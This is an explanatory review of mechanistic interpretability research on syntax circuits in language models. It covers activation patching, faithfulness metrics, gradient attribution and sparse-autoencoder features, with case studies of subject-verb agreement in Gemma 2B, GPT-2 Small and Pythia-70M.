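# Circuits for syntax in language models: subject-verb agreement, brackets and code structure

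## What a circuit is and how one for syntax is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Today's models make few grammatical mistakes in English, although nobody programmed rules of grammar into them. Training on large amounts of text adjusted their internal numbers, often billions of them, until the models predicted well. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which computations a model performs with those numbers. They usually explain these computations in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

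Researchers have traced circuits for subject-verb agreement, bracket matching and the structure of program code. It is less clear how neatly organized these mechanisms are. Syntactic ability might break into a few well-defined parts that the model reuses wherever the same grammatical problem comes up, and it might do so more readily than semantic ability, such as recalling a country's capital or keeping track of who owns what. Or it might consist of many small contributions that look like a mechanism only on the sentences researchers chose to study.

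Syntax suits this kind of research because a rule fixes the right answer. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are" whatever the facts about the keys, so scoring the model takes no judgement. It is also easy to build a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Removing the "s" from "keys" changes the correct verb and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. The words that must agree can also be far apart. In "The athlete that the managers like", a test sentence from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". A noun in the position of "managers" is called a distractor, and a model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would get this sentence wrong. A model that gets such sentences right must somehow carry the subject's number forward, and researchers can look for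 the mechanism that does this. Closing brackets in a program pose a similar problem, since the right kind of bracket depends on an opening one that may be dozens of symbols back.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of picturing what follows that most circuit research has adopted. At each token position runs a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

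r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m(i) is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, transforms it and adds it to the stream at the current position. The weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the transformation separately determines what information it copies. In the cabinet sentence, a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information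 that "keys" is plural.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, the neuron's activation, sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models of two to four billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

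After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, the raw scores that a final softmax converts into probabilities. Because the final vector is the sum of everything the components have added, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Any component's output can therefore be read directly as scores over the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct logit attribution. For example, multiplying a head's output by the column for "are" gives the amount the head adds to the logit for "are". The result is approximate because a normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the vector, and the method treats that scale as a constant. The method also misses a component's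 effects through later components.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show the scores a model might give to "are" and "is" after each half of a minimal pair, and then the scores after a researcher alters one attention head.

| Run | "are" | "is" | "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| "The key to the cabinet" | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2.0 |
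| Plural sentence, head's output from the singular run | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Singular sentence, head's output from the plural run | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The last column is the logit difference, the standard measure in this research. It is unaffected by components that raise "is" and "are" equally, such as one that only detects that a verb is due. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because components add to logits, whereas the same 2-point rise in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, partly because it picks up components that work against the right answer. It can still be misleading, since a patch that simply damages the model will flatten the model's scores and shift the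 difference, so it helps to look at both logits.

The third row of the table shows activation patching. The researcher runs the singular sentence and stores the output of one head at "cabinet". She then runs the plural sentence, replacing that head's output with the stored one, and all later layers compute their results from the altered stream. The logit difference drops from 3.0 to 1.0. The gap between the two sentences was 5.0, so this one head accounts for 2.0 of it, or 40%. Direct logit attribution can split that effect into direct and indirect parts. If the head's own output contributes 0.8 to the difference in the plural run and −0.6 in the singular run, the swap removes 1.4 points directly, and the other 0.6 must pass through later components that use the head's output.

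Patching in the opposite direction, from the plural run into the singular one, moves the difference from −2.0 to −0.5, a shift of 1.5 points rather than 2.0. The two figures need not match, because breaking the correct behaviour tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring it tests whether the component is sufficient. If agreement needs two heads at once, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either head is enough, breaking one has no effect, so a component can look less important than it is. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, and they cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the loss.

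The choice of sentence pair also limits what patching can find. Swapping "keys" for "key" reveals components that respond to number but misses those that do the same thing in both sentences, even if they are essential. The results in the table also cover only the kind of sentence tested, not questions or subjects joined by "and".

### Faithfulness and completeness

Patching one head tests one head. A circuit is a claim about a whole set of components, and to test it researchers disable everything outside the set and see how much of the behaviour is left. In the version that Marks and colleagues use,

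faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference over a set of test sentences, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. To ablate here means to replace an activation by its average over the dataset.

In another example with invented numbers, the test set contains sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", and averages are computed over singular and plural sentences together. The whole model scores m(M) = 3.0. With every component at its average, the model has no information about the subject but still slightly favours "are", so m(∅) = 0.5. With only the circuit running normally, m(C) = 2.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers four fifths of the score the model gains from information about the subject. The ideal value is 1. Hanna,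 Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a value above 1 suggests the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Leaving those out can also make an incomplete circuit look complete.

Completeness is the same ratio for the complement, the model with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. If the complement scores 0.75, the ratio is (0.75 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.1. The name is slightly misleading because the ideal value is 0, meaning that none of the ability remains once the circuit is gone (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Both faithfulness and completeness are needed because a model may have two independent routes to the right verb. If the circuit contains only one of them, faithfulness can be perfect while the complement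 performs just as well.

The result of an ablation depends heavily on the value that replaces the original activation. Many components rarely output zero, so setting them to zero puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. A drop in performance may then reflect that unfamiliar state rather than the loss of anything relevant to agreement. Hanna and colleagues note that some neurons reach magnitudes up to 20 times those of others in the same layer, and that recording their values imprecisely is enough to ruin a model's performance. Setting these neurons to zero would make them appear essential to any task.

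Zero ablation also removes information that is the same for every input, which changes what counts as part of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler wrote its weights from a program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the information, so it counts as part of the circuit, but substituting its value from another input changes nothing, so under that method it does not count. For agreement, substituting averages or values from the other sentence in the pair keeps what all the sentences have in common and removes what varies, which is usually what a researcher wants to study. Scores vary even among these methods, so a faithfulness score is of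 little use unless the ablation method is reported with it. The circuit for indirect object identification (naming the recipient of a gift), the best known in the field, recovered 87% of the logit difference under its discoverers' procedure, but Miller and colleagues got figures above 100% and below 0% by varying details of the ablation.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component. That is feasible for a few hundred heads but hardly for 300,000 neurons, each of them at several token positions. Most large searches therefore begin with an estimate, known as attribution patching:

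estimated effect = gradient of m with respect to the activation × (patched activation − original activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron has activation 4.0 in the plural sentence and 1.0 in the singular one, and the gradient in the plural run is 0.2. The estimated effect of patching in the singular activation is 0.2 × (1.0 − 4.0) = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component in the model.

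The formula extends a straight line from a single point, but the network is nonlinear. If the neuron feeds an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on "keys", a small change in the neuron makes almost no difference and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full change might redirect the head altogether. *AtP* (2024) documents many important queries and keys that the estimate misses for this reason. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explain only about a quarter of the variation in true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and tend to overstate the importance of connections by about a factor of two.

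In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear steps downstream of the component. The leading part of the error is the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the logit difference. The component's own curvature is a poor guide to this term, since the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding the second-order term in several small steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. A more common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over points between the two activations. Marks and colleagues use ten points.

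These refinements improve the gradient-based estimate, but the components it ranks highly still have to be tested by patching or ablating them. Li and Subramani ran two well-regarded attribution methods on the same tasks and compared the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Only 23% of the parts in either circuit were in both. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had a larger overlap, 56%.

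### Directions and features

Heads and neurons are the units built into the architecture, but a model need not store "plural subject" in any one of them. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Information is more likely to lie along a direction that involves many coordinates.

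*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such a direction. It amounts to activation patching in a transformed basis (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). The researcher picks a layer and a position and starts from an arbitrary direction d. For each minimal pair, she replaces only the part of the plural sentence's vector that lies along d with the corresponding part from the singular sentence. Gradient descent adjusts d over many pairs until this patch reliably switches the output from "are" to "is". If d also works on new sentences, that is evidence that subject number lies along it. But the method trains d to have a large effect, and that effect can be too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*,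 found that learned directions often move the output further than patching the entire vector does, in one case three times as far. This can happen only if patching the rest of the vector moves the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the model's own effect instead of maximising the effect. A learned direction's effect is therefore best compared with the effect of patching the whole vector.

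A sparse autoencoder needs no hypothesis about number or anything else. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's stored activations, and it rewrites each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both a large remainder and a large total of feature strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. Researchers use features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas a feature that is active on few inputs may have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". Features can then replace neurons in a circuit, and every test described above applies to them. The weakness of this method is that a circuit may also depend on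 the remainder, which nobody has interpreted. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, which have 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, the remainder still accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance.

### Two yardsticks: clean and reusable

A circuit is clean if it has few parts, each part has one role that a person can state, and it passes causal tests on inputs that were not used to find it. What counts as few depends on the unit. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, 20 heads would be between 2% and 9% of the heads and MLP blocks, while 200 neurons would be less than 0.1% of the neurons. The circuit's size also has to be reported with its faithfulness score, because adding components can raise that score. The hardest requirement is that the circuit also works on sentences with a different pattern from those used to find it. Researchers usually find circuits on sentences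 with one fixed pattern. If the subject is always the second word, for example, a component that responds to the second word will look like one that responds to the subject until somebody tests sentences with the subject in another position.

A mechanism is reusable if the same components serve several constructions, languages or tasks, but counting shared components is not enough to establish this. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, the circuits were stable across examples of a task but nearly interchangeable between tasks. Under one attribution method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With neurons as the units, the difference was 29.4 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from example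 to example. Much of what the head-and-MLP circuits shared was probably general machinery that any task needs. None of the six tasks is syntactic, and circuits for grammar may behave differently. Still, a head that appears in the circuits for both agreement and bracket matching is evidence of a common mechanism only if it does the same job in both and removing it leaves unrelated tasks intact.

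## Subject number in Gemma 2B and GPT-2: one head or several

Researchers began looking for the parts of a network that carry subject number before transformers became standard, when most language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time and update an internal memory after each. In an LSTM, a subject can influence a verb six words later only if its number survives every update in between. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to tell from an LSTM's internal state whether a sentence called for a singular or a plural verb. When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared. Using the classifiers to shift the state towards the right number just after the subject raised the model's accuracy on a set of long-distance sentences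 from 78.1% to 85.4%, so the network does use the number information in its state. The study did not establish how many units hold that information, because each classifier drew on all 650 units of a layer.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took the same network and set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Zeroing unit 988 cut accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%, roughly chance, but hardly affected sentences with plural subjects. Zeroing unit 776 did the reverse, cutting accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92.0% to 48.0%. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject until its verb, and its connections to the two number units keep the nouns in between from overwriting their contents. When the verb follows the subject directly, or after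 an adverb or two, the network can do without any one of these units, because other units that encode the number of the latest noun are enough.

A transformer doesn't have to hold the subject's number in a running memory, because an attention head can read from the subject's position at any later point. Researchers needed to find out which heads retrieve the number and how it is encoded. Early work answered the second question more clearly. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words, relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs. But when Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched GPT-2's attention heads one at a time in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, the positive and negative effects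 nearly cancelled out, and the researchers suspected that much of what they had measured was noise.

### From the subject to the verb in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, got a much sharper result in Gemma 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Their English sentences have a relative clause between subject and verb. They begin like "The executive that embarrassed" and stop just before the model must choose between "has" and "have". The sentences come in minimal pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

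They first patched the whole residual stream from one sentence of a pair into the other, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the patch changes the preferred verb only at the subject noun. In later layers, it has to be made at the last position, where the model predicts the verb. In the middle layers, the positions of "that" and the verb after it also carry some information about the subject. The information moves to the last position mainly at layer 13, where the output of the attention block has a large effect.

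Patching single heads at the last position narrowed this down to head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7, counting from zero), which had the largest effect on the logit difference. L17H4 had the second largest effect, and L17H7 pushed towards the wrong verb. L17H4 attends to the subject more than L13H7 does, while L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. L13H7 may collect the subject's number from later words that have already picked it up, though the experiments do not test this.

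L13H7 does little of the final work itself. Direct logit attribution shows that most of the direct push towards the right verb comes from the MLPs of layers 13 to 16, above all from MLP 13, and within MLP 13 mostly from one neuron, number 2069. Its behaviour depends on a peculiarity of Gemma's MLPs, which are gated. In a gated MLP a neuron's value is a product:

neuron value = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

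Here x is the residual stream at the current position, w_gate and w_in are two sets of the neuron's weights, and g is an activation function that rarely goes below zero. The first factor determines how far the gate opens. The second can have either sign, so the neuron can take large positive or negative values. When neuron 2069 is positive, the tokens it promotes most are "are", "were" and other plural forms, while when it is negative they include "is", "has", "was" and a few stray plural verbs from other languages.

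To connect the head to the neuron, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of L13H7's output with the neuron's w_in weights. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Several influential neurons in MLP 16 showed a similar pattern. They also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the head's outputs vary most. That direction alone clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones.

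This example of the last steps uses invented numbers. The head's output gives x · w_in = 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. If the gate factor is 1.5 in both cases, the neuron's activation is 3 or −3. For each unit of activation, the neuron's output vector adds 0.4 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 0.4 from the logit of "is". The logit difference therefore moves by 2.4, towards "are" for a plural subject and towards "is" for a singular one.

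Each component in this account has a role that can be described in a sentence, which is one of the requirements for a clean circuit. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not ablate everything outside these components, so the circuit has no faithfulness score.

### Why one signed direction is enough

Present-tense English verbs distinguish singular from plural, and the model's final choice between the two forms depends on a single number, their logit difference. Each component's output contributes to this difference roughly linearly, so a component that adds a vector for plural subjects and its negative for singular ones shifts the difference by equal amounts in opposite directions. The component needs no second direction for "singular", and zero can represent "no information". A single direction would be more awkward for three values, as in grammatical person, because one value would have to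 lie between the other two.

In Gemma, individual sentences fall on the expected side of the direction that separates the average singular vector from the average plural one. This is stronger evidence than the existence of such a direction, since any two points lie on a line. The dot products with the neuron's input weights also have opposite signs, and the neuron promotes singular verbs for one sign and plural verbs for the other. Gated neurons suit this code well. The output of an ordinary neuron, like those in GPT-2, can barely go below zero, so a model built from them would need either a second neuron for the singular or a default preference for singular verbs that the plural neuron overrides.

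A network doesn't have to use this code, though. An LSTM's memory cells can also take both signs, but the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied learned one unit for singular and another for plural.

BERT provides independent evidence that the sign matters. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found directions that separate singular from plural subjects and moved BERT's vectors to the opposite side along them. This reduced the share of correct verbs from 91.7% to 15.4%, whereas merely erasing the information would have left about half correct. Predictions for words other than nouns and verbs did not suffer, but the same change along random directions made them far worse. BERT's encoding of number was less compact than Gemma's appears to be. The strongest result required changing the vectors at every position,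 along eight directions, and moving them to four times their original distance on the opposite side. Changing the vectors at the subject alone left 57.5% of the verbs correct.

### The English direction in Spanish sentences

Spanish verbs also agree with their subjects, but the words are different, so a mechanism that had only learned to follow "executives" with "have" would not work in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had GPT-4 supply Spanish nouns and verbs, kept those that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and built pairs like the English ones. Patching found the same three heads in the same roles as in English, with L13H7 and L17H4 helping agreement and L17H7 hindering it. MLP 13 again had the largest total effect of any MLP.

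The last layers differed more. MLP 17 contributed notably more in Spanish than in English, and it contains neurons that serve other languages. One of them, neuron 1138, responds only to plural subjects, because L13H7's output opens its gate when the subject is plural and closes it when the subject is singular. The neuron then promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including the Italian "avevano" and the Portuguese "tenham". English and Spanish therefore share the head that carries the subject's number, but only some of the neurons that use it to promote the matching verb form.

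To test whether English and Spanish share the signal, the researchers took the main direction of L13H7's outputs on English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output on Spanish ones. In sentences with singular subjects, this made the average logit difference favour the plural verb, and subtracting it in sentences with plural subjects flipped the preference to the singular. The rest of the prediction barely changed. In one example, the forms of "to be" among the ten most likely tokens changed from "era", "es" and "fue" (was, is, was) to "son" and "eran" (are, were), while common words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list.

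A direction found in one language controls the verb in another, which is stronger evidence of reuse than a list of shared heads. But the researchers chose how strongly to push along that direction using a separate set of sentences, and the push may be larger than anything the head produces by itself. Patching the head's whole output would show whether the effect is exaggerated, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found it was for some learned directions.

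The pattern recurred in two related models. The head that separates singular from plural along one direction is L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B, which is from the next generation. Steering Spanish sentences with the English direction in Gemma 2 2B reduced the logit difference considerably but reversed it completely only for plural subjects. All three models belong to the Gemma family, and English and Spanish are fairly closely related. Later work covers more models and languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages and five model families and found partial overlap between agreement heads. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a one-dimensional number signal in the main agreement head of Pythia-1B, L13H7, which has the same layer and head number as the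 one in Gemma 2B by coincidence.

### Verb conjugation in GPT-2 Small

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) reached a very different result for GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model from 2019. The study tested the model on short prompts such as "Alice", where the correct continuation is "walks" rather than "walk". Other versions changed the subject to "Alice and Bob" or a pronoun, added an introductory word, or called for a negated, irregular or past-tense verb.

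Africa first patched each of the model's 144 heads with its activation from a contrasting prompt and ranked the heads by their effect on the logit difference. He then went down the ranking and kept each head that improved the circuit's accuracy, while every head outside the circuit received an activation from another prompt chosen at random. For the simplest prompts, this produced a circuit of 12 heads in seven layers, with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For each harder setting, he started from these 12 heads and added more.

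| Setting | Example | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alice: walks, not walk | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun | She: walks, not walk | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Plural | Alice and Bob: walk, not walks | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | Alice does not: walk, not walks | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | Alice: walked, not walk | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
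| Prefix | Surprisingly, Alice: walks, not walked | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice: eats, not eat | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The results give only weak support to the apparent pattern in GPT-2, where agreement relies on a fairly small set of heads for simple sentences and on most of the model's heads for harder ones. With two verb forms to choose from, chance is 0.5, and the full model reaches only 0.70 on the base prompts. All of those prompts have a singular subject, so a set of heads that favoured "walks" whatever the subject would have passed the test. This is a serious possibility, because on plural subjects the circuit was right only 53% of the time, even with 11 more heads.

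The number of heads also does not measure how hard agreement is. The smallest of the expanded circuits, those for pronouns, plurals and negation, are also the least accurate, so their size mainly reflects where the search stalled. Some of the large circuits concern other abilities. For example, choosing between "walks" and "walked" after "Surprisingly, Alice" is a matter of tense, since "walked" is the same for every subject. The irregular setting took 85 additional heads, but a harder agreement rule cannot explain this, because "eat" becomes "eats" by the same rule that turns "walk" into "walks". Africa is sceptical of conclusions from the poorly performing circuits, since a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that help only in combination.

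The roles of the 12 base heads are also uncertain. Africa compared their attention patterns on four short sentences and sorted them into loose groups, such as heads that attend strongly to the subject and heads that spread their attention over all earlier words. But each sentence began with its subject, and many heads attend to the first token regardless of grammar. He notes that some of these heads may have nothing to do with agreement.

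### How far the two results really disagree

The contrast between one head and 12 arises partly because Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for the components with the largest effects, while Africa looked for a set of heads that could do the task with all the others disrupted. Such a set has to include heads that prepare information for the important ones, so it will usually be larger. In Africa's first stage, GPT-2 also had a leading head, L11H7. He left the MLPs out of his analysis, so he could not have found a counterpart to neuron 2069.

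The sentences also differ in ways that probably matter. In Gemma's sentences, noun endings show the number. In "Alice and Bob" neither name is plural, so the model has to work out the number from "and", and nobody tested Gemma on such subjects. Africa's base prompts put the verb right after the subject, while Gemma's sentences put a clause between them. Finlayson and colleagues found that when subject and verb are adjacent, the effects of GPT-2's most important neurons keep growing towards the last layer. When anything separates the two, even one adverb, the effects peak in the upper-middle layers and then fall to zero. Africa's strongest heads were mostly in the last layer, which fits the pattern for adjacent words. GPT-2 might use entirely different heads when the subject and verb are further apart.

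Two other papers give better evidence than Africa's that GPT-2 computes agreement by several routes. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports no single circuit in GPT-2 whose ablation substantially harms agreement, and suggests that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. Only one of them, L6H0, is among Africa's 12. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model now preferred a continuation that suits a bed ("made") to one that suits a flower ("blooming"). On a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as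 the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This effect was not reliably larger than that of forcing four random heads, but it was reliably larger on a second measure, which covered all possible next words.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may be redundant, or that they may have mattered earlier in training and since lost their function. Their experiment is only indirect evidence about number, because it changes attention at the verb, while the model predicts "is" or "are" one position earlier. A GPT-2 counterpart of L13H7 would have to act at that earlier position, where the experiment did not change attention.

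## Agreement in Pythia-70M: circuits of sparse-autoencoder features

Knowing that an attention head matters for agreement does not show what it contributes, because its output is a vector that can carry several kinds of information at once. Single neurons are smaller units but often no easier to interpret. For example, Marks and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-70M that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and more strongly on tokens with capital letters or numbers. Finding directions with distributed alignment search requires a hypothesis about how the model works. Marks and colleagues wanted interpretable units that they could find without one, so they built their circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders.

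Pythia-70M is a six-layer transformer with 70 million parameters, from a family that the research group EleutherAI released for studying how language models develop during training. It is tiny by current standards, so the search takes little compute. Marks and colleagues also ran the agreement experiments on Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders that Google had already published.

### Features as parts of the model

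For Pythia-70M, the researchers trained one autoencoder on the token embeddings and three on each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. In compact notation, each one splits an activation vector x into features, a constant and a remainder:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

At the word "girls", for instance, x might be 5 times a "plural noun" direction plus 3 times a "young person" direction, plus b and ε.

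The strengths fᵢ are never negative, so a feature's sign cannot separate singular from plural the way the sign of the output of Gemma 2B's main agreement head does. A circuit of features will therefore usually need separate features for singular and plural, which can make the circuit look larger than one made of signed directions even if the underlying computation is the same.

Because the model may depend on ε, Marks and colleagues keep it and replace x with the whole right-hand side while the model runs. The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same, but researchers can now patch or ablate each fᵢ and each ε separately. Each fᵢ and each ε is a node of the circuit. An error node is a much cruder unit than a feature, since it represents a whole vector of uninterpreted information.

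### From minimal pairs to a circuit

Finlayson and colleagues generated the test sentences from templates. Marks and colleagues adapted four of the six sentence types and left out the two in which only adverbs separate subject and verb, such as "The kids gently admire". The result has become a standard benchmark for agreement circuits. Arora and colleagues, who reuse it, describe a split of 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 others for testing it.

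| Sentence type | Example | Noun that changes | Verb to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents | are, not is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers | like, not likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete | does, not do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries | have, not has |

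In the first two types, the subject comes directly before its verb. In the other two, a phrase containing another noun separates them. Each sentence and its partner differ only in whether the noun in the third column is singular or plural.

For each pair, the procedure uses integrated gradients to estimate what would happen to the output if a node took its value from the partner sentence:

estimated effect = (1/N) Σ ∇m(αa + (1 − α)a′) × (a′ − a)

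Here a is the node's activation in the original sentence, a′ is its activation in the partner sentence, and ∇m(…) is the gradient of m when the node has the value in brackets. The sum runs over α = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N, with N = 10. The measure m is the log probability of the verb that fits the partner sentence minus that of the verb that fits the original. It equals the logit difference, because the normalising term of the softmax cancels. With this choice of sign, a positive effect means the node helps the model make the verb agree with its subject.

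Averaging gradients can reveal a large effect that a single gradient misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a "singular noun" feature has activation 4 in "The teacher" and 0 in "The teachers", and m is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". At activation 4, the feature's influence has levelled off, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 4) = 0. At activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gradients are −0.8, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. Their average is −0.45, so integrated gradients with N = 4 gives −0.45 × (0 − 4) = 1.8.

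For a change to one node alone, this estimate approaches the true effect as N grows, because integrating a function's slope gives its total change. However, it requires more computation. Nodes that do not depend on each other can share a run, but nodes in successive layers need separate ones, so the computation grows with both N and the depth of the model. Arora and colleagues also point out that integrated gradients originally varied the model's input step by step. The version here varies an internal activation as if it were an input, so the original method's guarantees may not carry over.

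Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate for features and error nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate there. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work for a likely reason why attribution patching is inaccurate in the residual stream. The activations there are large and the normalisation step that follows is nonlinear, so a linear estimate is inaccurate. The errors can be much worse in bigger models. When they tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Large with the indirect object task, its estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of only 0.006 with the true effects.

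The procedure then averages each node's estimated effect over all pairs and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. It scores connections similarly, estimating for a connection from node u to node d how much u affects the output by acting directly on d, with every node between them held at its original value. For the circuits that cross a phrase or clause, the thresholds were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for connections. The same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes, which is possible because the templates always put the same kind of word in the same place.

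The method can also be applied to a single input instead of a pair, with zero in place of a′. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which uses the same approach, justifies this choice for features, but not for neurons, on the grounds that a feature is nonzero only when it moves the activation away from its average.

### How many features agreement needs

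About 100 feature nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on the test pairs, averaged over the four sentence types. When Marks and colleagues used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. They also ablated nodes in the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated Pythia's ability to choose the right verb, while removing neurons took hundreds to have the same effect.

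Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got the same figures, about 100 nodes against 1,500 neurons, using a different method of estimating effects that takes one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. Their experiment, which covers three of the four sentence types, confirms that the result does not depend on integrated gradients. It uses the same autoencoders, so it does not show whether others would give the same result.

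The comparison with neurons overstates the advantage of features. There were 64 times as many features as neurons to choose from, which makes it easier to find a few that fit the task closely. More importantly, the "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs. Many of these coordinates have no special status in the architecture, and Arora and colleagues later found that the neurons inside the MLPs do about as well as features.

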